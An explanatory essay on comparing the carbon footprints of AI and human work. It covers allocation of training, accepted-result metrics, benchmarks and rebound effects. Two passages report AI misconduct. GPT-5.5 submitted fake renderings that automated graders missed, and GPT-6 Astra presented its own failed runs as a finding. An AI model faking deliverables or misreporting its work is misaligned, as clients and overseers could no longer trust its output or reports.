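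Those 640 people could do far less work than GPT-4, though. A writer who takes 100 minutes per page would finish about 43,000 pages in a career. Early ChatGPT answered that many queries in about six minutes, assuming 10 million queries a day as Tomlinson and colleagues did. Spread over a career's pages, an American's upbringing adds 6.9 kilograms of CO2e to each one. The model's development adds less than that per page once the model has written more than about 28 million pages. A popular model would easily pass that number, but a research model with few users might not.

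### What a childhood is for

Dividing the 300 tons of CO2e from an upbringing by working hours gives about 4.2 kilograms per hour, two and a half times an American's average footprint per hour of life. This assumes that an upbringing's only product is work, but people also use what they learned as children to make friends, vote and raise families. Spreading the 300 tons over every hour of 60 adult years reduces the figure to about 0.6 kilograms.

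Even that treats the first 20 years only as preparation for the rest. Those years are a quarter of an 80-year life, and they matter to the child whether or not the adult ever writes for a living. Wong's objection to treating people as products therefore affects the accounting too, because an allocation rule has to specify what purpose a burden serves. A model's uses should carry the whole burden of its training because developers train it to be used, whereas parents rarely have a child in order to produce a worker.

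Heavy use of AI helps pay for the next model, but nobody would have more children if publishers ordered twice as many pages next year. Someone defending the comparison could answer that employers benefit from 20 years of care and schooling they did not pay for. That is true, and it may be a good argument for taxing them to fund schools, but their demand for writing is not why the writer was raised.

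Choosing whether a model or a person writes a single page doesn't change the resources used to train the model or raise the writer, because both have already happened. For a large, lasting increase in AI use, a consequential assessment, which counts the effects of a decision, should include some future training. The corresponding decision for human labor is whether to prepare more people for an occupation, which affects the resources used for professional education rather than for raising children.

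Professional education is therefore a better counterpart to training a model than raising a person is, and it has a much smaller footprint. Suppose a writer takes a two-year course of 3,600 hours, and the classroom emits 440 grams per student-hour, like the office in the invoice study. The course emits about 1.6 tons, which adds 22 grams to each hour of a 72,000-hour career, or 37 grams to each page. If only the course is counted, the model would need to write about 5 billion pages, rather than 28 million, before its development emitted less per page than the writer's education.

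An analysis that counts failed training runs for the AI should also count people who took the course and never worked in the field. If half the students did something else, the course would add 74 grams to each page written by those who stayed. This correction is simple for a two-year course but makes little sense for a childhood, because raising someone who never becomes a writer is not a failed attempt to produce one.

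Including upbringing also risks double counting. The broadest estimates of a worker's footprint already include dependents. If an analyst adds the worker's own childhood too, each childhood is counted twice, once in the parents' footprint and again in the child's own footprint as a working adult.

### Evolution and a trillion words

Altman's appeal to evolution has a different problem, because AI also depends on human evolution. Tom's Hardware argued that the AI side should include human evolution and the Renaissance too, since people designed the first computers. Language models depend on that history even more directly because they learn from human writing.

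Adding the same ancestral emissions to both footprints also pushes their ratio toward 1, and a large enough addition makes any two products seem to have nearly the same footprint. Suppose a page produces 2,900 grams of emissions when a person writes it and 4 grams when a model does. If an analyst adds a ton of ancestral emissions to each, the ratio falls from about 700 to 1.003.

The writing that models learn from is more recent, and it would have a large footprint under the rules some analysts apply to human work. Suppose a model learns from a trillion words. At 300 words an hour, people spent 3.3 billion hours writing them. Using an American's whole-life hourly footprint, that comes to 5.7 million tons of CO2e, more than 1,000 times the footprint of the whole Olmo 3 project.

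It would be unreasonable to count all the resources used to write the trillion words of training text toward the model, because people wrote that text for other readers and would have written nearly all of it anyway. By the same reasoning, a writer's childhood shouldn't be counted toward a page they write. An analyst who includes the childhood because the page couldn't exist without it has to include the trillion words for the same reason.

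Developers also build new models on work done for earlier ones. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that Moshi's overhead looks unusually high partly because its developers had just founded their lab and started from scratch. Established labs reuse lessons from previous projects, so some of the experiments behind a new model are counted toward an older model, if they are counted at all.

### Counting both or neither

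Ren and colleagues left out both model training and human education. They lacked reliable data on how often people use each model, and they expected each use's share of the training to be small. Tomlinson and colleagues counted training but not the writer's upbringing.

The table below shows how much these choices matter for a 500-word page written in the United States. For the AI, it uses the high estimate of 4 grams for producing the page and adds 1.9 grams for development, which is GPT-4's full 190,000 tons spread over 100 billion uses. For the human, it starts with either the writer's whole-life footprint or the electricity for a 4-watt laptop.

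| Added to the comparison | Human-to-AI ratio, whole-life footprint | Human-to-AI ratio, laptop only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor upbringing | 710 | 0.7 |
| Model training only | 480 | 0.4 |
| Upbringing only | 2,400 | 1,700 |
| Training and upbringing | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| Training and a two-year course | 490 | 7 |

If the comparison already includes the writer's whole-life footprint, the choice changes the ratio only about fivefold, and the AI has the smaller footprint in every row. If it includes only the laptop, adding an upbringing changes the ratio more than 1,000-fold and reverses the result. Even the two-year course reverses it, because it adds 37 grams per page, while the laptop emits less than 3.

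For one more page from a popular model, it is better to leave out both training the model and raising the person, since neither is avoidable and both are hard to allocate. But leaving out training would mislead an organization deciding whether to build a specialized model. If people used a model like Moshi a million times, its development alone would add about 320 grams to each use, 80 times the high estimate for producing a page.

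## When have an AI and a person done the same job?

A page is a weak functional unit because it specifies the length of a text but not whether the text is accurate, useful or acceptable to whoever asked for it. Spreading the same content over two pages instead of one also halves the footprint per page, which makes padded writing look more efficient.

Units based on computing have the same weakness. In their worked example, Fernandez and colleagues use a batch of requests as the unit, and a batch is the same size whether the answers are right or wrong. That is good enough for comparing ways of running one model, which is their purpose, but not for comparing a model with a person, because the two may give answers of very different quality.

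A better unit is one accepted result, meaning work that meets a standard stated by whoever needs it. The standard might be a set of tests for a program, or the client's approval for an illustration.

### The footprint per accepted result

Let *m* be the model's own footprint for one attempt, including whatever share of hardware and training the analyst counts. Let *c* be the hours a person spends prompting and checking per attempt, *p* the chance that an attempt is good enough to keep, and *r* the hours of repair that a kept attempt needs. With *f* and *q* again standing for the hourly footprints of the person and the person's equipment:

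footprint per accepted result = [ *m* + *c* × (*f* + *q*) ] / *p* + *r* × (*f* + *q*)

Dividing by *p* spreads the failed attempts over the successes, including the time somebody spends checking them.

Suppose a model emits 4 grams of CO2e writing a 500-word page, the high estimate for a current model. A person spends ten minutes prompting and checking each draft, keeps half the drafts, and spends 15 minutes fixing each one they keep. At an American's whole-life footprint of 1.7 kilograms an hour, ten minutes adds 283 grams and 15 minutes adds 425. The accepted page has a footprint of (4 + 283) / 0.5 + 425, or about 1,000 grams. A person who writes the page alone in 100 minutes has a footprint of about 2,900 grams, so the human-to-AI ratio is about 3, compared with about 710 when the prompting, checking and repairs are left out.

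The formula also shows how reliable a model must be before it is worth trying. If kept attempts need no repair and a person alone takes *H* hours, the AI route has the smaller footprint when:

*p* > [ *m* + *c* × (*f* + *q*) ] / [ *H* × (*f* + *q*) ]

When the model's own footprint is small, the success rate it needs to break even is roughly the checking time divided by the time a person takes to do the whole job. If checking takes 10 minutes and writing takes 100, the model needs to succeed a little more than 10% of the time. The threshold is the same if the person tries the model only once and does the job by hand when it fails.

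People also produce work that nobody accepts, but comparisons rarely count it. Cheung and colleagues took their human times from contestants who submitted solutions, so the average excludes people who gave up. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to both sides. If a freelancer's work is acceptable nine times in ten and the client starts again the tenth time, the human footprint per accepted result rises by 11%.

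### Recalculating the programming tasks

The programming study by Cheung and colleagues contains enough detail to try this. They gave GPT-4 each problem and up to four chances to correct its code after a failed test. If it still failed, they gave it a hint from the contest organizers' published explanation and up to three more queries. GPT-4 solved only three of the 12 problems without a hint and never fully solved six.

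The table below counts 1.7 kilograms for each hour of a person's time, instead of counting only a laptop's electricity, and includes the time people would spend helping GPT-4.

| | Task 1983-A | Task 1983-B | Task 1983-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person working alone | 444 s | 2,216 s | 2,361 s |
| Time for a person helping GPT-4 | 0 s | 842 s | 2,757 s |
| Share of tests passed in the end | 100% | 100% | 0% |
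| Footprint of manual work | 210 g | 1,046 g | 1,115 g |
| GPT-4 queries and laptop | 2 g | 15 g | 20 g |
| Footprint of AI-assisted work | 2 g | 413 g | 1,320 g |

GPT-4 succeeded on 1983-B after a person worked out the hint. The AI-assisted route has less than half the footprint of manual work, compared with about 26 times in the original calculation. The new ranking doesn't depend on counting the person's whole-life footprint. It holds whenever an hour of the person's time accounts for more than about 39 grams of emissions, and the office alone accounts for 440 grams in the invoice study.

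On 1983-C, GPT-4's code passed no tests even with the hint, so a person had to finish the job. Finishing it took longer than writing the program from scratch, so using the AI has the larger footprint, whatever footprint the analyst assigns to an hour of human work.

Cheung and colleagues modeled the time of the people who helped GPT-4 from other studies of programmers instead of measuring it. They assumed that understanding a task takes 38% of the time needed to do it. When the final code passes no tests, their formulas always give a time 1.168 times as long as working alone, because the person does the whole job and also reads and edits the failed code. A programmer who saw immediately that the code was useless would lose less time.

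They also left out the time it takes to write prompts and paste in error messages. Counting one minute per query would add about 180 grams to the AI-assisted route's footprint on 1983-B, which would still be smaller.

Over all 12 tasks, manual work comes to about 9.2 kilograms and AI-assisted work to about 6.4. The second figure includes a repair time of 1,459 seconds for task 1983-D, but the study's own formula gives about 200. Using the formula's value lowers the AI-assisted total to about 5.8 kilograms. AI assistance therefore reduces the footprint by 31% to 38%, depending on the repair time. GPT-4's queries account for only about 3% of the AI-assisted footprint.

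### When the model needs no help

Newer models surpassed GPT-4 long ago, and a current reasoning model could probably solve 1983-C at the first attempt, although it may have seen the published solution in training. Chung and colleagues found that the chips used an average of 1.3 Wh per problem-solving response. Doubling that to cover the rest of the server and the cooling gives about 2.6 Wh, which emits about 1 gram of carbon dioxide on the average American grid.

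If a person spends five minutes entering the problem and checking the answer, that adds 142 grams. The total is then 143 grams, about one-eighth of the 1,115 grams for manual work. The person accounts for more than 99% of the 143 grams, so a more efficient model would make almost no difference. Spending one minute less on checking would save 28 grams.

Success also changes the result when analysts count only electricity. Cheung and colleagues calculated that manual work on 1983-C used 2.95 Wh, about the same as the current model's 2.6 Wh. With GPT-4, the AI-assisted route used about 31 times as much as the manual one. The current model's figure is lower partly because it leaves out training, which made up most of GPT-4's figure, and partly because the model needed one query instead of eight.

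### How often AI succeeds at paid work

Contest problems come with tests that show whether an answer is right. Most paid work has no such tests, so researchers have to ask people whether they would accept the finished work.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each AI result with a professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest success rate, 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

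The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, which carries a whole-life footprint of about 19.6 kilograms. For the AI route, suppose each attempt emits 1.07 kilograms, the high estimate for a multi-hour agent task, and a person spends an hour briefing the agent and checking the result. The footprints per accepted project are then:

| Best agent | Projects accepted | Retrying until one attempt succeeds | One attempt, then a person if it fails |
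|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 111 kg | 21.8 kg |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | 17 kg | 19.2 kg |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 6.7 kg | 14.2 kg |

The last column is more realistic because an agent that can't do a project may fail every time. On these assumptions, trying the agent increased the footprint in 2025 and now reduces it by about a quarter. The break-even success rate is about 14%.

This calculation assumes that the projects AI fails at take people as long as those it completes. In programming, jobs that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

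The agent's energy use is less certain. Fable 5 improved partly because a second agent reviewed its work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. A higher success rate can therefore mean a larger footprint per attempt. If each attempt emitted five times as much as the table assumes, the break-even rate would rise to 36%, and the November agent would save only about 5%.

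Replacing the human checker with an AI model would remove most of the remaining human time but make the success rate unreliable. When the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's developers, tested automated graders, the graders overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 2.5. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. An analyst who used the automated scores would underestimate the footprint per accepted result by about the same factors.

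Upwork built a similar test from 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job, and an agent had to meet every critical one, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*. Because Upwork chose only jobs that people had completed, the freelancers' success rate is 100% by design, which again leaves human failures out of the comparison.

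### A score of 65% can mean no accepted work

In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt per task, and no human help.

The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. Since no result was acceptable without repairs, 0.65 is not the chance of acceptance, and the footprint per accepted result has no finite value.

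How much repair the work needs depends on which criteria it misses. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fixing this would require rerunning the experiment, however well written the rest of the report was. Someone who missed the error might accept a wrong result, which the formula would then count as a success.

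Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, although GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round. Two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The same work can therefore count as done by a contractor's standard but not by an employee's, so the functional unit has to state which standard applies.

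Epoch AI's tests also leave out some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A comparison for charts could assume that AI succeeds more than half the time, but one for research design would have to include a lot of human work to fix the AI's output, so an average of the two would not accurately describe either task.

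### Checking what happens afterward

Sometimes researchers can measure whether work achieved its purpose, instead of relying on reviewers to judge whether it looks acceptable. In breast cancer screening, for example, a missed cancer may show up later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support examined one group's scans, and two radiologists without AI examined each scan in the other group.

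The AI-supported radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs working without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that AI support prevents missed cancers. The results as a whole are good evidence that radiologists with AI support did the job at least as well as the pairs without it.

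An analyst could use one woman screened as the functional unit here without assuming equal quality, an assumption the writing studies required. The trial establishes equal quality only for radiologists working with AI, not for AI alone. Interim results showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. If the remaining readings take as long as before, the human-to-AI ratio for reading scans can't exceed about 1.8, even if the software uses no energy.

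### A colleague, a spelling checker or nothing

Even when the quality is equal, the comparison depends on what would have happened without the AI. The table below shows four possibilities, again at 1.7 kilograms per hour of a person's time. It assumes that a person spends ten minutes prompting and checking when the AI writes a page, and one minute when it answers a question.

| What the AI replaces | Footprint without AI | Footprint with AI |
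|---|---|---|
| A colleague who writes a 500-word page | 2,900 g | 290 g |
| A spelling checker, on a page the writer still writes | 2,900 g | Up to 4 g more |
| Five minutes with a search engine | 140 g | 30 g |
| Nothing, because nobody would have written the page | 0 g | 290 g |

An AI's work should sometimes be compared with a colleague's. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7%. These workers may still have the same coworkers, who now do other work.

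When the AI replaces a spelling checker, the writer still spends 100 minutes on the job, so the writer's emissions stay the same and the AI's are added to them. Dividing the writer's 2,900 grams by the AI's 4 grams would give a large ratio, but it would compare the whole job with a small part of it.

When a chatbot is compared with a search engine, the result depends on whether the person trusts the chatbot's answer. If they ask the chatbot and then spend five minutes searching to confirm its answer, the footprint is about 170 grams, more than for the search alone. Electricity is a minor factor. Google estimated in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh, about as much as a short chat prompt uses now.

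Even in a single case, it can be hard to tell which comparison applies. The UC Irvine article describes how Tomlinson and Torrance started using ChatGPT after months of work on a paper about animal communication and law had produced only two paragraphs. Tomlinson later described getting a new draft 45 seconds after telling the AI what was wrong with the last one. ChatGPT was doing a co-author's work, but no other co-author was going to do it. Without ChatGPT, they might have written the paper more slowly or abandoned it. By the time of the article, they had written several papers about AI with ChatGPT's help but still hadn't published the one on animals.

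The job can also change once AI is available. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours. Comparing such a project with the smaller one a client would previously have ordered treats two different jobs as the same.

### Work nobody would have paid for

Many AI outputs have no human counterpart because hiring a person would have been too expensive. Tomlinson and colleagues compared an AI image with a $200 commissioned illustration, but few people would pay $200 for a picture to send to a friend. Without AI, the rest would probably use a stock photo or send no picture.

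A single ratio for all AI images therefore depends on the share that replace a commission. In that study, an American illustrator's picture has a footprint of 5,500 grams and an AI image has one of 2.2 grams. If every AI image replaces a commission, the illustrator's footprint is 2,500 times the AI's. If one in 100 does, the 100 images emit 220 grams and replace one picture at 5,500 grams, so the ratio is 25. The footprints are equal when one AI image in 2,500 replaces a commission.

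The required share is much higher if the illustrator's footprint is defined more narrowly. A 4-watt computer running for 3.2 hours emits about 5.5 grams, so two in five AI images would have to replace a commission for emissions to be equal. Neither calculation includes the time people spend prompting and choosing among the images.

Counting accepted results doesn't solve this problem, because the person who orders the work may have different standards from the people who receive it. In the UC Irvine article, Tomlinson worried that AI would make it easy for people to fill the internet with "garbage" instead of taking time to refine their work. A website owner who publishes thousands of such pages has accepted them all, even if no reader wanted them. The owner would never have paid people to write them, so multiplying the number of pages by a writer's 2,900 grams would credit the AI with replacing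 work that nobody would have done.

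## What is saved when AI takes over a task?

If a page takes an American 100 minutes to write, their total carbon footprint over that time is about 2,900 grams of CO2e. Most of those emissions would occur even if AI wrote the page, so the ratio of human to AI emissions doesn't measure how much using AI would reduce emissions.

On the human side, a consequential assessment counts only the avoidable footprint. This includes electricity for a computer that the worker switches off, and office space and commuting if these really shrink. For the same 500-word page, it depends on what the writer does instead:

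| What happens when AI writes the page | Avoidable footprint |
|---|---|
| The writer starts another job at the same desk | 0 g |
| The writer switches off a 4-watt laptop | 2.6 g |
| The writer switches off a 75-watt laptop | 49 g |
| The employer needs less office space and the writer drives to work less | Up to 2,400 g |

The full effect on emissions has three more terms:

net change = AI burden − avoidable footprint + freed time + shifted income + extra output

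A negative result means AI reduces emissions. The last three terms can be positive or negative, and each can easily be larger than the AI burden.

### Time, money and extra pages

Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged that freed time could lead to new environmental impacts, though they didn't count them. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, call this a time rebound effect. For example, a person whose vacuum cleaner saves them an hour may spend it reading, shopping or traveling. If a writer uses the time AI saves to drive 20 miles, the car emits about 8 kilograms of CO2e, as much as 2,000 AI-written pages at 4 grams each.

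There is little evidence on how freed time affects resource use. Luccioni and colleagues cite early research suggesting that automating chores and office work increases resource use overall. They also cite a Google study in which AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%. The two findings concern different activities, and neither measures the resources used in a writer's spare hour.

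When a client uses AI instead of a worker, the client keeps most of the worker's pay, and spending that money also causes emissions. By Ren and colleagues' prices, a page costs about $12 from an American writer on the minimum wage and 8 cents from a model, so the client saves nearly $12. If an average American spends $50,000 a year and causes 15 tons of emissions, that is 300 grams per dollar, or about 3,600 grams for $12. Total emissions stay the same if the client's spending emits as much per dollar as the writer's, but if it emits 10% more, they rise by 360 grams, which is 90 times the high estimate of the AI's emissions for the page.

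A writer who loses a job and can't find another will probably consume less, so the household's emissions may fall. But a pay cut would have the same effect without any AI. An analyst who counts the drop as a saving should also report that the household became poorer.

Extra output means AI work that doesn't replace human work, plus whatever people do because of it. Tomlinson and colleagues imagined AI tailoring every book, film and school worksheet to each person's tastes, which nobody would pay people to do. Such work can also increase consumption directly. Luccioni and colleagues give the example of targeted advertising, where one additional purchase could cause many times the emissions of the advertisement itself.

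### Twelve pages

Extra output can cancel the saving from using AI. By Tomlinson and colleagues' figures, a 75-watt laptop emits 27 grams for each page a person writes, and ChatGPT emits 2.2 grams per page. If AI saves only the laptop's emissions, the saving is gone once people generate about 12 AI pages for each human page they replace (27 / 2.2 = 12.3). If the writer's whole-life footprint were avoidable, it would take about 640 AI pages. With a 4-watt laptop, even the first AI page emits more than it saves.

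Current figures of 0.04 to 4 grams for a 500-word AI page give a wider range. The table below shows how many AI pages cancel the saving from one human page. The last column adds the electricity a laptop uses while someone spends ten minutes prompting and checking each AI page.

| Writer's laptop | AI footprint per page | Break-even, AI only | Break-even, with prompting and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
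| 75 watts | 0.04 g | 1,200 pages | 9.9 pages |
| 75 watts | 4 g | 12 pages | 5.5 pages |
| 4 watts | 0.04 g | 65 pages | 8.7 pages |
| 4 watts | 4 g | 0.65 pages | 0.6 pages |

In the last column, the break-even can't exceed ten pages however efficient the AI becomes, because prompting and checking ten pages takes as long as writing one. The limit doesn't apply to unchecked pages, but those are the least likely to replace a writer's work.

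People could reach these numbers without publishing anything extra, because a dozen drafts could go into a single accepted page.

### Sixteen empty desks

Companies claim much larger savings when they count emissions from commuting and offices. Gosmar and Zenezini projected that handling 100,000 invoices a year would emit 17.7 tons of CO2e with manual work and 5.4 tons with AI and human reviewers. The 12.3-ton saving comes from cutting the staff from 23 people to 7. It assumes that each job cut eliminates all the emissions attributed to one worker's commuting, heating, air conditioning and office equipment, which are 3.5 kilograms a day for 220 working days.

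Emissions from commuting and heating may not fall when AI takes over the work. If the company moves the 16 people to other work in the same building, they still drive in and the building still needs heating, so total emissions rise by whatever the AI emits. If it lays them off but keeps the floor, their commutes stop until they find new jobs, while most of the heating continues. If it gives up the floor, the company's own emissions fall, but the next tenant will heat the space. Some office emissions can also move into people's homes. Luccioni and colleagues point out that remote work reduces the need for offices but leads people to want home offices, and so bigger homes.

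However, the AI would reduce emissions overall even if only a small fraction of the claimed saving were real. Gosmar and Zenezini assumed two queries per invoice at 0.5 watt-hours (Wh) each, plus 50% for the data center's cooling and other overhead. That comes to 150 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and 45 kilograms of CO2 a year. The office emits the same amount for every 13 days one employee works, and the AI is projected to eliminate 3,520 of these working days. Avoiding 1% of them would more than offset the AI's emissions. If the AI used ten times as much electricity, avoiding 4% would be enough.

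The size of the assumed workforce is harder to accept. Processing 100,000 invoices by hand at about 120 seconds each takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Gosmar and Zenezini assumed 20 people for data entry and validation and three more for supervision, training and audits. They explained that their staffing includes work beyond the processing itself, but 20 people could spend about 21 minutes on each invoice. For the AI system, they assigned five people to review 15% of the invoices, which would take only 188 hours a year at 45 seconds each.

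If we count only the processing and reviewing time, at the same office emissions per hour, manual work emits about 1.5 tons and the AI route about 0.13 tons. This raises the reduction from 69% to 91% but lowers the amount saved from 12.3 tons to 1.3. Both estimates are projections, since the system had processed only 955 documents by January 2026.

### Four hundred laptops

In their supply-chain study, Gosmar and colleagues counted laptops, at 60 watts for eight hours a day, but not offices or commuting. They assumed a company handles 5,000 documents a day. A person needs 5 to 30 minutes per document without AI and 30 to 120 seconds with it. The more autonomous version adds one AI agent to prepare the documents and another to check the results.

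| Per day | Manual | AI-assisted | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 70 to 400 | 7 to 28 | 7 to 28 |
| Electricity | 36.3 to 194.7 kWh | 6.1 to 16.2 kWh | 9.8 to 20.5 kWh |
| CO2 | 10.5 to 56.1 kg | 1.8 to 4.7 kg | 2.8 to 5.9 kg |

On these figures, the AI-assisted process reduces CO2 emissions by 83% to 92%, and the more autonomous one reduces them by 73% to 90%. The headline claim of a 90% to 97% reduction is higher than the calculations behind it support.

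A laptop's electricity use is easier to avoid than an office's heating, because someone can switch the laptop off. But the saving depends on up to nearly 400 operators doing so. If they move to other tasks instead, their laptops stay on, and the AI adds about 2.7 kWh a day to the total.

Counting only laptops also makes the result sensitive to how much electricity the AI uses. In the combination least favorable to AI, manual work needs 70 operators and the AI-assisted process needs 28. Switching off the other 42 laptops saves about 20 kWh a day, or 4 Wh per document. Gosmar and colleagues assumed that the AI uses 0.545 Wh per document, well below that saving.

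However, in a real example from the study, processing an eight-page invoice took about 11,900 tokens and a calculated 357 Wh. At that rate, 5,000 documents would use nearly 1,800 kWh a day, nine times the highest manual figure, which would reverse the study's conclusion.

The 357 Wh figure is almost certainly a mistake. It assumes 30 Wh per thousand tokens, while another calculation in the same paper assumes 0.24 Wh. At the lower rate, the invoice would take about 3 Wh. AI would still save energy, but in the least favorable case those 3 Wh would offset most of the 4 Wh saving.

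### Cheaper work, and more of it

Both company studies keep the number of documents fixed. That is reasonable for invoices, because suppliers don't send more of them when reading them gets cheaper. But people can produce more pages, pictures and software when producing them gets cheaper.

A direct rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency lowers the price of something and people use more of it. Michigan Public (2025) gives the example of fuel-efficient cars, which make each mile cheaper and so lead people to drive more. Total energy use still falls if the rebound is small, but it rises if the extra use exceeds the whole saving. The second case is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

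What separates the two cases is the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose an efficiency gain divides both the energy and the price of a unit of computing by *k*, and the elasticity is *ε*. Use then grows by a factor of *k*^*ε*, and total energy changes by a factor of *k*^(*ε* − 1). If energy and price both halve, the results are:

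| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 0.9 | +87% | −7% |
| 1.2 | +130% | +15% |

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists better efficiency and elastic demand as the conditions for a direct rebound. But any response of demand to price causes some rebound. An elasticity above 1 is necessary only for total energy use to rise.

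Researchers have measured this for cloud computing, the technology most like AI that has a longer record. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates from about 0.5 to 1.2. The highest is for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, and nearly all the more recent ones are below 1.

For AI itself, the best estimate of the price elasticity of demand is about 1.1. It comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. The paper compared how much customers bought from each seller as prices differed and changed. Because the model was the same, differences in quality couldn't explain much of the result.

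The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because some of the response came from customers switching between sellers. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues concluded that Jevons' paradox is unlikely in the short run. They left open whether it happens over several years, since companies take time to find uses for cheaper AI.

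*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, also found that demand responded weakly to price overall. The exceptions included some very cheap, fast models, which developers built into so many products that total token use rose.

A jump in the use of one model can be a misleading sign of growth in total AI use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80% and its Terra model by 20%. OpenAI's announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), attributes the cuts to efficiency gains. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold while the models were discounted on OpenRouter. But most of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, so these increases greatly overstate any growth in total AI use.

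All these estimates concern cheaper computing. Replacing a person with AI lowers the price of a page much more, by a factor of about 150. If demand for pages had an elasticity of 0.5, people would want about 12 times as many (150^0.5 = 12.2). If each AI page emits 4 grams, that increase would be just enough to cancel the emissions saved by not running a 75-watt laptop. If the office and the drive were also avoidable, the elasticity would have to be about 1.3 to cancel the saving. The real response could be quite different, because nobody has measured demand over such a large price change and readers' time is limited.

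Some of the savings also go into better AI instead of more pages. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025 because they moved to more capable models. If stronger models use more energy, the AI burden per page will fall more slowly than efficiency improves.

### What the totals show

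Several papers infer a rebound from the growth of AI as a whole. Luccioni and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even as the chips became more efficient. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds the same pattern in training and argues that efficiency gains enabled the growth. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite better efficiency and more renewable energy purchases.

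The growth continued as efficiency improved, but these figures don't show that the efficiency gains caused it. AI also became far more useful over the same period, and investors put more money into it. To measure the rebound, an analyst would need to know how much AI people would have used if efficiency hadn't improved. They might have used less AI but still consumed more energy than they actually did, because each use would have required more.

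*How Hungry is AI?* (2025) accepts that AI uses much less energy, water and carbon per task than human labor, but argues that use grows faster than efficiency improves. The first claim relies on the writing comparisons, and the second has to hold year by year. For example, Google reported a 33-fold drop in energy per median prompt, which *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) discusses as a possible source of rebound. If the average prompt improved as much as the median one, people would have to send 33 times as many prompts before total energy returned to its earlier level.

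Luccioni and colleagues are cautious about Jevons' paradox, and cite critics who think it oversimplifies the links between efficiency, economic growth and behavior. They also acknowledge that similar alarms about computing during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated efficiency gains. In their example of a logistics company, AI may reduce the fuel each van uses, but if faster delivery encourages people to order more often, the vans may drive more miles in total. An analyst would have to measure both effects.

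### From one page to a lease

Someone defending the larger savings could object that one page written in one afternoon is too small a case to judge by. Over several years, employers choose how much space to rent, builders decide whether to put up another office, and people choose jobs and homes, so a footprint that is fixed today may become avoidable by the time a lease ends.

This is a good argument, and it applies even to single pages. Suppose an employer gives up space for 16 people once AI has taken over enough of their work. At 1,760 hours per person per year and 100 minutes per page, AI must take over about 16,900 pages a year. The page that tips the decision saves 12.3 tons, by the invoice study's figures, and the others save nothing. Since nobody knows in advance which page that will be, the expected saving per page is 12.3 tons divided by 16,900, or about 730 grams, which equals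 an office's average footprint for the time a person takes to write one. An analyst looking several years ahead can therefore reasonably count office emissions, even though they would be zero in a decision about this afternoon.

This saving depends on the 16 people not needing desks and commutes elsewhere. If they find new jobs in other offices, most of the emissions continue, but society gains the work they do there. If a former invoice clerk becomes a teacher, society gets both the invoices and the teaching, with about the same emissions from offices and commuting as before, plus a little from the AI.

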